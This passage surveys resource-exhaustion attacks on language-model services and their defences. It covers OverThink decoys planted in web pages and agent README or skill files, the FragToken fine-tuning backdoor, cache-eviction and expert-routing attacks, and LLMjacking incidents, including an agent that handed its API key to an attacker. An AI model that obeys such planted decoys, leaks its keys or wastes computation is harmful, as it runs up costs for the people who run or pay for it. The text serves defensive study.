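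The attacker next has a language model write variations on the decoy, measures how much reasoning each one causes, and uses the best as examples for the next round. The attacker can do this on a different model from the one under attack. The planted text must also give the model a plausible reason to solve the decoy. If it only tells the model to solve a puzzle and not mention it, the model tends to ignore the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the solution affect a minor detail of the answer, such as a single word.

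They report that reasoning grew up to 13-fold on FreshQA (a set of factual questions), 46-fold on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and 12-fold on MuSR (questions that require several steps of reasoning about a story). In one example, a question about Mars took 10,624 tokens instead of the usual 384. In a smaller test on o1, reasoning grew about 15-fold and every answer was still correct.

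This attack is much harder to notice than a strange prompt or a rambling reply. The user has done nothing unusual and gets a good answer, perhaps a little late. Providers usually hide the reasoning, so neither the user nor the application's developer sees the decoy in it. The developer can see a higher token count, but reasoning length varies a lot between questions. Users who pay a flat subscription have no reason to check. The attacker doesn't need an account and the requests come from real customers, so limits on suspicious accounts don't help.

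The planted text can still reveal the attack. A filter can remove a decoy that is unrelated to the rest of the page. Kumar and colleagues also made decoys that fit the page's subject and tied them to facts the model needs, so a filter that removes the decoys may remove those facts too. On the Mars question, these decoys caused less reasoning (5,888 tokens). The model may also recognise the trick. In one failed attempt, its reasoning described the task as inappropriate and possibly manipulative.

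### Agents and repeated tool calls

An agent can waste computation on actions as well as on text. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times for one task. If a planted instruction repeatedly directs it to get more information, or a faulty tool keeps returning an error that looks temporary, the agent may keep calling tools until something outside the model stops it.

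The cost grows faster than the number of calls, because the agent's software normally sends the whole history to the model each time. If the history starts at c tokens and each call adds a tokens, then n calls to the model involve

nc + an(n − 1)/2

input tokens. With 5,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added each time, ten calls involve 95,000 tokens and a hundred calls involve 5.45 million. Ten times as many calls therefore involve 57 times as many tokens. A server that keeps the KV cache between calls avoids recomputing most of them, but the cache still takes up memory.

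For a 2026 revision of their paper, Kumar and colleagues tested coding agents in Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode by planting decoys in 90 synthetic projects. A third of the decoys were in README files, a third in code and a third in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a type of task. The decoys increased token use by up to 17 times overall and by up to 12.7 times in skill files. In one run, the agent used 9,693 reasoning tokens instead of 215 to write a blackjack game, a 45-fold increase, so the 17 and 12.7 figures are presumably averages. The tasks were small, and a decoy of the same size would add proportionately less to a job that takes an agent hours.

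These decoys mainly prolong the reasoning between actions. Kumar and colleagues describe another attack, OTora, that first provokes excessive tool calls and then adds text that prolongs the reasoning. An attacker has to test OTora repeatedly against the running agent, but can prepare an OverThink decoy elsewhere.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues adds attacks that spread beyond a single conversation or outlast it. In CORBA, a prompt copies itself from one agent to the next and keeps the whole group busy. LeechHijack makes an agent do the attacker's computing tasks alongside the user's. Even without an attacker, agents that control a computer, such as OpenClaw, can start background processes with no clear end, which may keep using the machine after the agent has replied.

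### The same text in more tokens

In FragToken, the attacker is a contractor a company hires to fine-tune a model. The contractor alters the model before handing it over, and the company runs it on its own servers. Every ordinary question then costs more to answer, and the attacker needs no further access.

The attack works because a model can write the same text in different tokens. A tokenizer might always encode "therefore" as one token, but the model could also produce it as "there" and "fore", or letter by letter. The software joins the pieces, so the reader sees the same word. Models rarely split words this way because the tokenizer split their training text in its standard way.

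Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers split into the smallest possible tokens. The model then used 4.1 times as many tokens as the standard encoding of the same text, but its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 82% to 72%, a drop that a company would probably notice.

They therefore made the training easier in three ways. They used the model's own answers, so that it had to learn only the new divisions and no new content. They also split each answer only part of the way. If full splitting would make it R times as long, their usual target was

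1 + 0.5(R − 1)

times its normal length, within fixed limits. For an average answer, R was 4.55 and the target was about 2.8. Finally, they formed the larger pieces by following the tokenizer's own rules for merging characters, which kept the pieces closer to what the model had learned.

With these changes, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used on average 2.0 to 2.5 times as many tokens as with the standard encoding. Three models were 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, and the fourth was more accurate. In the test on 50 ordinary questions, generation took 2.4 times as long, although the visible answers were 10% shorter.

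The optimised prompts in the table above affect only the requests that contain them, so they added at most 12% to the total generation time when one request in ten was malicious. FragToken made the same mix of requests take about 2.6 times as long because it also slowed the other requests.

Wang and colleagues tried five checks for strange prompts and repetitive output. Together these flagged 18% of FragToken's exchanges and 22% of the unmodified model's, so they did not help detect the attack. None of them compared the number of tokens the model wrote with the number the tokenizer would normally use for the same text, although the researchers used that comparison to measure the inflation. It takes little computation, and a company could run it on a few hundred answers before accepting the model from the contractor.

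## How costly requests slow a shared service, and the limits that contain them

A request that uses a lot of computing time or memory can slow other customers' requests on the same server. Memory often runs out first, since each request keeps its KV cache on the GPUs until its reply is finished.

### How much memory a request holds

Each layer of the model divides a token's keys and values among several key-value heads, so the cache needs

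bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head width of 128 and two-byte numbers needs 327,680 bytes of cache per token, or about 0.33 MB. A request with 32,000 tokens of prompt and reply therefore takes up about 10.5 GB. If a server has 80 GB left for the cache after loading the weights, seven such requests nearly fill it. The same space would hold about 40 requests of 6,000 tokens, the average length on OpenRouter in late 2025.

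### What happens when memory runs out

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the default scheduling in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. New requests wait in a queue and start in order of arrival. If the first one doesn't fit into the free memory, the scheduler doesn't check the rest of the queue, so shorter requests that would fit have to wait too.

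Meanwhile, the running requests keep growing. When they need more memory than the server has, the scheduler evicts the request that started most recently and returns it to the front of the queue. Older versions of vLLM copied the evicted request's cache to main memory. Newer versions delete the cache, so the model later has to reprocess the prompt and everything it had already written. When memory is almost full, an attacker can use a few extra tokens to trigger an eviction that may force the server to reprocess thousands of tokens.

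### When long replies harm other customers

Li and colleagues tested the effect of long replies by sending their ThinkTrap prompts to a server with four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, a consumer model from 2018. They sent only ten prompts a minute and allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens. At first, each prompt added about four minutes of work. After 80 prompts, memory ran out and many requests failed or timed out. Their abstract reports that throughput fell to 1% of normal, but that figure comes from a different test. According to their introduction, they sent five prompts a minute in that test to a server with 16 Ascend processors.

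Wang and colleagues found that LoopLLM attacks did almost no harm to other customers. When the attacks made up 50% to 75% of requests to an Nvidia L40S GPU running vLLM, other customers waited at most 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. Continuous batching explains this result, since a long request occupies only one place in the batch.

The difference probably comes from memory and software. Continuous batching protects other customers only while the cache has room. Li and colleagues ran the model on a system with little memory, using Transformers, a general-purpose library that isn't designed mainly for serving many customers.

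A third test fits this explanation. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) optimised prompts to make a model generate self-doubting text and keep reasoning. On a simulated service, the attack raised the number of requests running at once from 2.2 to 17.4 but filled only 17% of the cache. The wait for a first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

Larger servers can fill up too. Li and colleagues also attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model running on eight Ascend processors with 64 GB each. Even with a loop detector, the service collapsed after several tens of prompts. The model has the same dimensions as the example above, so if its weights took up 140 GB, the remaining memory would hold about 35 requests of 32,768 tokens.

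An attacker can also target memory. In Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack, the attacker first fills the cache with long replies, then uses shorter ones to cause repeated evictions. The attacker estimates how full the cache is from how fast their own tokens arrive, because each step takes longer when the GPU has more cache to read. The table shows other customers' average wait for a first token, in seconds.

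| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

Each Fill and Squeeze run cost less than a dollar at typical API prices. The table also shows that ExtendAttack alone did more damage on the DeepSeek model than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts, so Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they call earlier attacks largely ineffective.

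The attack depends on vLLM's default settings and on a timing model trained on matching hardware. When the researchers spread the model over eight GPUs without strengthening the attack, the extra memory made the attack ineffective.

### Sending most tokens to the same GPU

A mixture-of-experts model can slow down even when its GPUs have memory to spare. In each layer, a router chooses which blocks of weights, called experts, process each token. Providers often put different experts on different GPUs. Every GPU has to finish its share before the model can continue, so if most tokens go to one GPU, the others have to wait for it.

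Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, caused this imbalance with prompts that repeat a single token. The copies have nearly identical internal representations, so the router sends them to the same experts. At worst, the busiest GPU receives

min(k, e) / (k / g)

times its fair share, where k is the number of experts chosen per token, e the number of experts on each GPU and g the number of GPUs. Mixtral chooses two of its eight experts. With one expert on each of eight GPUs, the busiest GPU can get four times its fair share.

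On eight GPUs, the attack increased the time to the first token by 20% to 148% across 13 models when every prompt in the batch was an attack. Such a batch contains no other customers' requests, so it affects them only by keeping them in the queue. When attacks made up half of the batch, the increase was 7% to 65%. Spreading the experts across more GPUs made the slowdown worse. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the increase with a full batch of attacks rose from 22% on eight GPUs to 115% on 32.

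On commercial APIs, the repetitive prompts took about two to seven times as long as normal ones. GPT-OSS-20B took 3.7 times as long there, compared with 1.2 times on Huang and colleagues' own eight GPUs. They couldn't see how the providers had set up their servers, so uneven routing may not explain the whole delay.

Providers can place the most vulnerable experts on separate GPUs, but this does little for models that use very few experts per token. They can also spread the experts over fewer GPUs. A cap on reply length doesn't help, because the extra delay comes while the model processes the prompt. A simple check for extreme repetition should catch the basic version of the attack.

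### Requests that crash the server

A single request can stop a service if it triggers a bug. In 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-48942, that let a customer crash the server by sending an invalid JSON schema (a template for the format of the reply). Another flaw, CVE-2025-48956, let anyone who could reach the server, even without an API key, exhaust its memory with one web request that had an extremely large header.

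The developers fixed both flaws, but operators have to install the patches. Operators can also put a gateway in front of the server to reject malformed or oversized requests. Usage quotas offer little protection against such bugs, since one request is enough to trigger them.

### Caps on input and output

Miao and colleagues tried several common defences on their simulated service.

| Condition | Requests running at once | Cache in use |
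|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| Attack without a defence | 17.4 | 17.3% |
| Cap on reply length | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 16.3% |
| Blocking the attacker's IP address | 7.4 | 7.6% |
| The same, but the attacker changes addresses | 19.3 | 18.7% |
| Loop detection | 9.1 | 9.2% |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% |

The cap on reply length was among the most effective. A shorter reply finishes sooner and also holds less memory while it runs. Suppose r attack requests arrive per second, each reply grows by v tokens per second, and every reply reaches the cap of L tokens. Then rL/v requests run at once, and on average they are half finished. If each token takes m bytes and the prompts are short, the requests hold

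memory = m × r × L² / (2v)

At ten requests a minute, 30 tokens per second and 0.33 MB of memory per token, the attack could fill 977 GB under a cap of 32,768 tokens. A cap of 4,096 tokens, one eighth as large, would limit it to about 15 GB, one sixty-fourth as much memory.

Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about caps on reply length. On their server with four old GPUs, only a limit of 128 tokens kept the speed stable. A limit of 256 still allowed a severe slowdown, and 1,024 was almost as bad as no limit. But these results may reflect the server's limited capacity more than a weakness of caps. At ten requests a minute, the server had six seconds for each. If it gained little from batching, it would have had to generate 43 tokens per second to keep up with 256-token replies, but only 21 for 128-token replies. A modern server that batches efficiently could allow much longer replies.

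A cap on prompt length limits the computation needed to process the prompt and the memory it takes up. The cache holds both the prompt and the reply, so a provider can also cap their combined length.

### Counting tokens instead of requests

Limits on requests per minute don't account for the length of each request. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) write in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* that such limits also waste capacity, because they hold back busy customers even when the server has room. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also limit tokens per minute. A provider can't know a reply's length in advance, but it can reserve the maximum the customer has allowed and release whatever the reply doesn't use.

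*Equinox* (2025) points out that the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of resources. For example, one 10,000-token reply has as many tokens as twenty 500-token replies. If the prompts are short and the model writes at the same speed, the long reply's memory use multiplied by time is 20 times that of the short replies combined, because its early tokens stay in the cache until it ends.

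*Equinox* proposes predicting how much work each request will take and keeping two counters, one for fairness to users and one for resource use. An attacker could undermine a prediction based on past behaviour by sending ordinary requests before the demanding ones, so the scheduler still has to correct its estimate as the reply grows.

### Fair scheduling between customers

Sheng and colleagues designed a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of the service each customer has received.

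1. When there is room in the batch, the scheduler chooses the waiting customer with the lowest counter and starts that customer's oldest request.
2. It adds the request's input tokens, multiplied by a weight, to the counter.
3. After each writing step, it adds the new output tokens, usually with a higher weight because they take more work.
4. When a customer with no waiting requests sends a new one, the scheduler raises their counter to at least the lowest among the waiting customers.

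The last step prevents a customer from saving up credit while inactive and then flooding the server.

Suppose input tokens have a weight of 1 and output tokens a weight of 2. An attack request with 20 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens adds 8,020 to the attacker's counter. An ordinary request with 500 input tokens and 250 output tokens adds 1,000. If both customers always have requests waiting, the ordinary customer gets about eight requests through for each attack request. When nobody else is waiting, either customer can use the whole server.

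Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unfair the scheduler can be. For any two customers who always have requests waiting, the difference in the service they receive stays below

2 × max(input weight × longest prompt, output weight × M)

where M is the number of tokens that fit into the batch. With the 80 GB cache from the first example, M is about 244,000, so the limit is about 976,000 units, or nearly 1,000 ordinary requests. This is a worst case, and the gap cannot grow beyond it however long the attack lasts. The limit is so high because the scheduler never interrupts a request once it has started, even if the reply turns out to be very long.

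Li and colleagues tested a stricter version that pauses a request after a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, and sends it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when one user attacked it, but it also slowed honest customers who needed long replies.

Either version is fair only between accounts, so an attacker with 99 accounts competing against one honest customer can get up to 99% of the service. Providers therefore have to link related accounts, as they do to detect distillation. Wang and colleagues also recommend limiting how much cache each customer can hold. This stops one customer from filling the memory, but only if the provider applies the limit to the person or company behind the accounts.

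### Stopping loops during generation

A server can also stop a reply that starts repeating itself. Li and colleagues tried a detector that flags four-token sequences that recur too often in a recent stretch of text. It failed to stop ThinkTrap because the replies the attack produced repeated ideas in varied wording. The detector also reduced throughput from the start, since it had to inspect every reply.

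Zhang and colleagues describe two alternatives in their survey. RecurrentDetector looks for repeating patterns in the model's internal activations. PD³F combines scheduling with an adjustment that makes the stop token more likely. Miao and colleagues tested PD³F on school mathematics problems, along with Chain of Draft, which prompts the model to reason in brief notes.

| Condition | Average tokens per reply | Correct answers |
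|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99.4% |
| Attack without a defence | 13,346 | 70.4% |
| Attack with PD³F | 6,698 | 55.9% |
| Attack with Chain of Draft | 5,088 | 34.6% |

Both defences shortened the replies, but even the shorter ones were 12 times as long as normal. They also made the answers less accurate.

### A defence that updates itself

*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to stop prompts that waste computation before they reach the model. Each prompt goes through three checks. The first compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks and blocks the prompt if the similarity exceeds 0.6. The second looks for exact passages from known attacks. The third uses a separate language model to assess whether the prompt is likely to waste computation.

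If an attack gets through and causes an unusually long reply, another program tests parts of the prompt on an isolated copy of the model to find the part responsible, then updates the database. For a new kind of attack, SHIELD also tests new instructions for the language model that does the third check and keeps the ones that work best. None of this requires retraining a model.

The researchers compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter and another filter based on a language model. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

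| Attack | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's main advantage is against AutoDoS, whose readable prompts often get past a perplexity filter. The perplexity filter did slightly better than SHIELD on EOGen, although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently achieved the highest scores.

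The three checks take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. SHIELD saves time when it blocks an attack early, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three, which adds about 1.8 seconds. In Wang and colleagues' tests, customers normally waited less than 0.2 seconds for a first token. The evidence on false alarms is limited. SHIELD's researchers chose the similarity limit using 100 prompts and found no false alarms at that setting. Even if all 100 were legitimate, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%.

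The main experiments don't include an attacker who knows how SHIELD works. Such an attacker could rewrite a prompt until it passed the first two checks, then get past the third with a plausible request for a long task. The attacker could learn from each refusal which wording to change. SHIELD also learns only after an attack succeeds, so an attacker who kept inventing new variants might get each one through at least once. Investigating each success would use more of SHIELD's computing power.

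An attacker might use the updates to block honest customers' requests. If a prompt combined an ordinary business request with something that caused a very long reply, the investigation might record the business request as malicious. SHIELD could then block similar requests from everyone. Human review of updates would reduce this risk but slow the response to new attacks.

### What honest customers lose

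Every limit on long replies also affects honest customers, many of whom pay for reasoning models to work through hard problems at length. A cap of 4,096 tokens would have cut off many of the attempts at Mathematical Olympiad problems that Kumar and colleagues measured. A customer who gets half a solution may also try again, which would make the provider repeat the work.

Monitoring for excessive reasoning has the same problem. A provider can measure how long a model has been reasoning, but often can't tell whether another 1,000 tokens will lead to a solution. Zhang and colleagues point out that most existing methods for shortening reasoning are designed to make ordinary requests more efficient and offer no guarantee against a deliberate attack.

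A provider can reduce the burden on honest customers by applying strict limits only when memory is scarce. Fair scheduling partly does this by letting anyone use spare capacity, and it can also give customers who pay more a larger share. But Wang and colleagues found that their attack cost 40% less when ordinary traffic had already filled much of the cache, so a provider may have to restrict long requests when the most customers are waiting.

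## Denial of wallet and stolen access to paid models

A denial-of-wallet attack is meant to run up the victim's bill. Judging by public cases, it is more common for a thief to use or resell the victim's access, with the bill as a side effect.

### From serverless functions to language models

Cloud customers faced this risk long before they paid for language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites a 2008 blog post in which Hoff called it "economic denial of sustainability". The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing. A developer uploads a small program, called a function, and the cloud provider runs it whenever something triggers it, such as a visitor uploading a photograph. The developer pays for the time the function runs. If thousands of requests arrive at once, the provider automatically starts more copies,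 so a flood that would have knocked an ordinary website offline increases the developer's bill instead.

In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) defined the attack as deliberately triggering functions on a large scale until the victim runs out of money. An attacker can trigger more functions or make each one run longer. To measure the second effect, they uploaded images of different sizes to a function that makes thumbnails. The function took 0.24 seconds for a 540-pixel image and 9.9 seconds for an 8,640-pixel one, about 41 times as long.

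Kelly and colleagues expected the most effective attacks to be slow. A program they called a leech would trigger functions at a rate that looked like normal traffic. They calculated that 1,000 computers, each sending 2,000 requests an hour, would cost the victim roughly $40,000 a month. A company might do this to a new competitor, which could mistake the traffic for real customers and borrow money to expand. This was all theoretical, as they knew of no recorded attack.

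Their figures put the cost at about 0.003 cents per request, so the attacker needed many computers. A single request to a language model can cost thousands of times as much.

### Who pays for the extra use

| Arrangement | Who pays for extra use | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | The account holder | Quotas, a spending cap or a prepaid balance, if there is one |
| Flat subscription | The provider | The plan's usage cap, after which the subscriber has to wait |
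| Rented GPUs | Whoever rents them, if the number of machines can grow | The number of machines the account may start |
| Own hardware | The owner, through electricity and lost capacity | The size of the hardware |

A company that charges its users a flat fee but pays its provider by the token is especially exposed, because heavier use raises its costs but not its income.

Renting a fixed number of GPUs gives some protection, but an intruder who controls the account can rent more. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes such a case from a September 2026 Google report. The attacker got into a company's cloud account with a leaked access token from GitHub, applied for a larger GPU quota in the company's name, and kept several large machines running at its expense.

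### What an attack costs

For a service that charges by the token,

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens costs $0.03 + $0.45 = $0.48. At one such request per second, the bill is $41,472 a day.

At the same prices, the average OpenRouter request of late 2025, with 5,400 input tokens and 600 output tokens, would cost about 2.5 cents. The amplification factor, the cost of an attack request divided by the cost of an ordinary one, is therefore about 19. Nearly all the extra cost comes from the output, so an attacker would use one of the methods described earlier to lengthen the reply. If the application capped replies at 1,000 tokens, the same attack would cost $3,888 a day.

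The attacker may spend almost nothing. Ten thousand tokens of English are about 40 kilobytes of text, so a day of these requests is only 3.5 gigabytes, which a home internet connection can easily send. The application may supply most of the input from its standing instructions and retrieved documents. But the attack works only if the attacker can use the application for free or has a stolen key, because an attacker who paid by the token would lose as much money as the victim.

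Quotas can also limit the damage. The attack in this example uses 2.4 million tokens a minute. If the provider allowed the account only 500,000, the bill could not exceed $8,640 a day.

Real bills from 2026 can be much higher per request than in the example above. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a case from a study by Google and its security company Mandiant. A thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call, four times as much as in the example. At that price, one call a second would cost about $173,000 a day. The report doesn't name the models or give the number of tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from higher prices and how much from longer requests.

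### Damage or free use

The security company CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from what it calls cost harvesting by the attacker's motive. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes LLMjacking as taking over a company's access to language models and using it for the attacker's own purposes. In cost harvesting, the attacker increases the bill to hurt the company.

Someone who only wants to cause damage doesn't need the answers and can send the most expensive requests the account allows. A thief who wants to use the model as an assistant has good reason to use it sparingly, so that the victim doesn't notice. Resellers also lose the key if the victim notices, but their customers may have paid a flat fee and have no reason to save tokens.

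### How thieves get access

Some developers publish API keys without realising what the keys can do. For years, developers put Google API keys for services such as Maps in public websites and apps. TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* reports that Google's guidance had told them to. When a developer later enabled Gemini in the same project, anyone who found the public key could also use it to run Gemini at the developer's expense. Truffle Security found 2,863 active keys of this kind, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*.

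Thieves also search for keys on a large scale. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, converted them back into readable code and scanned them for passwords and keys. ITmedia reports that some malware now searches developers' computers for the settings files of AI tools, which often contain keys in plain text.

A password or key for a whole cloud account can be worth more than a key for one model, because it may let the thief turn on new services. Cloud providers often leave AI models off until the customer asks for them, but this offers little protection. In several of the incidents that Mandiant investigated, the intruder turned on AI services that had been off. A company can therefore get a large bill for a language model even if it has never used one.

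Companies that use several models often send their requests through a gateway, a program that holds the keys for all the models. Help Net Security reports that one attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Another group tricked people into pasting active access tokens into a fake sign-up page, which let the group bypass passwords and two-factor login.

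### How thieves test and resell it

The security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024, when it published the first account of the attack. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes thieves who got cloud credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. Their software could test credentials for ten AI services. It tested access to Amazon's service by requesting a reply of an impossible length. The request generated no text, but the error message showed whether the account could use the model. The thieves also checked whether the account kept logs of prompts and replies.

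The software also referred to a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from many people and forwards them using a pool of keys. A reseller's customers can then use the models without seeing the stolen keys, and the reseller can replace a key when it stops working. Google calls the larger such services "LLM Mixers". Help Net Security reports that one group may break into the victim's account while another runs the resale business.

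Criminals add stolen keys to these services within minutes of getting them, according to research by Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, that Smith cites in *AI Token Jacking*.

The low prices strongly suggest that much of the access is stolen. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that discounts reach 97% and that some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. A service called Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys.

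The victims lose far more than the resellers earn. The thief who ran up a bill of nearly $1 million in eight hours was supplying keys to Jet Night, which would need more than 16,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month. A reseller doesn't pay for the tokens, so it can still profit by selling them at a tiny fraction of their price.

Demand also seems to have grown. According to ITmedia, Google found that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. Some of this access goes to companies that want to distil a model, as described earlier, and some to people who want answers they couldn't get through their own accounts.

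### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people from one such network in a Virginia court, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, collected customers' credentials from public sources. Some members wrote tools to get around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, and others adapted the tools and sold access at several price levels. Buyers used the tools to make sexual images, including images of celebrities who hadn't consented.

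The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. One wrote in an email that a proxy had more than 3,500 users and that thefts from Microsoft's service might total millions of dollars. This person may have had a grudge, so these numbers are weak evidence.

The wider trade kept growing even though Microsoft expected the case to deter others. The case may still have deterred this group. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* had already reported ten times as many model requests in LLMjacking attacks in July 2024 as before. In November 2026, Jamie Collier of Google's threat-intelligence team said Google had seen only a few incidents at the start of the year but now saw a real criminal ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed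 LLMjackingiem*.

### The largest bills of 2026

In February 2026, somebody used a stolen Gemini key to run up $82,314 in charges in 48 hours. The victim was a Mexican software company that had three developers and normally spent $180 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*. Its daily spending rose nearly 7,000-fold, to almost exactly the rate in the example above.

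A month later, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2026) gives an unusually detailed account. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, with a dashboard meant to be restricted to certain Google accounts. The dashboard's code, written largely by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check. The attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key, and used the key for three weeks.

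| Victim | How the thief got in | Duration | Charges | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican software company | Google API key | 48 hours | $82,314 | $1,700 |
| METR | An agent revealed the key | 3 weeks | About $600,000 | $1,200 |
| Unnamed company (Jet Night) | Stolen API keys | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | At least $120,000 |

The credits would have cost a paying customer $600,000, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

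The choice of defence depends partly on how much the thief spends per hour. Checking the account every morning limits the loss to about $29,000 at the METR thief's rate, but at the third victim's rate the whole loss can happen overnight.

Google's study found that some companies were charged over $100,000 in a single day. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but it quotes Google as saying only that one group "quickly" ran up more than $100,000. Even at the average rate in the Jet Night case, reaching $100,000 would have taken about 50 minutes.

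Besides running up a bill, thieves may use a stolen key to attack other organisations. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, stole their targets' AI keys from the targets' software suppliers. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe a digital-identity platform and continue an earlier attack on a non-profit. Anthropic doesn't say how much this cost the key's owner. The attacks would at first have looked to the AI provider like activity by a legitimate customer.

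### Exposed servers

Thieves can use a model without an API key if the owner of the server has left it open. Many people run open-weight models with programs such as Ollama, and some accidentally expose them to the internet without a password.

Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign that Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. The attackers found open servers through public search engines for internet-connected devices, and often tried to use them within hours after they appeared in the results. After testing a server, they offered access to it through a marketplace at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day, on honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attackers. The count therefore indicates how hard people were looking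 for open servers, but not how many real owners lost anything.

When someone steals access to a self-hosted server, the owner loses capacity and electricity but gets no bill from a provider, so the theft may go on for longer. The thief also avoids the provider's monitoring. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that Sysdig found someone using an open Ollama server to run an automated attack tool, although the tool had not yet been used on anyone else. According to SiliconANGLE, Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of installing open-weight models in other organisations' cloud accounts, where commercial model providers can't see its prompts.

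### Why victims notice late

A request made with a stolen key looks valid to the provider, and the victim may not notice it. METR was used to large bursts of activity and odd error messages from its own tests, so the extra traffic didn't seem strange. Its dashboard did not show all users when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. METR also received no invoice because its credits were free.

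Small thefts are even harder to spot. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that a thief who doesn't automate heavy use might never be noticed, while one who uses two billion tokens a day would probably cause a visible spike.

Thieves also try to avoid discovery. Some send only tiny requests when they test a key. One created a backdoor account that looked like an internal tool for reducing bills. TechRadar quotes Google's description of another who kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, and watched the victim's billing page to see the financial effect.

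### How often the bill is the goal

Few public cases fit the original idea of denial of wallet. Real data was so scarce that Kelly and colleagues later built a simulator to generate artificial attack traffic.

CrowdStrike's 2026 report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, lists cost harvesting as the most common "Impact" technique in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. But according to THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026), Impact techniques together made up 8% of the techniques CrowdStrike observed, so cost harvesting accounted for at most 8%.

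The reported motive also fits theft better than sabotage. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes both LLMjacking and cost harvesting to criminals who want money, and driving up a stranger's bill earns them nothing unless they can use or sell the answers. In its main example, from May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's account in two minutes. This looks like LLMjacking, because the requests varied in length and went to several models, and many seemed to come from a reseller's customers. The company would have faced a large bill whether the aim was theft or sabotage.

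Accidents can run up a large bill in the same way as an attack. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, Yue (2026) investigated an unexpected $600 bill from Google. Yue had built an imitation of the discussion site Hacker News on which Gemini invented each page when a visitor opened it. Google's search crawler follows links to find new pages, and every page on the site contained new links, so the crawler never ran out of pages to open. Yue paid Google for the text Gemini generated each time.

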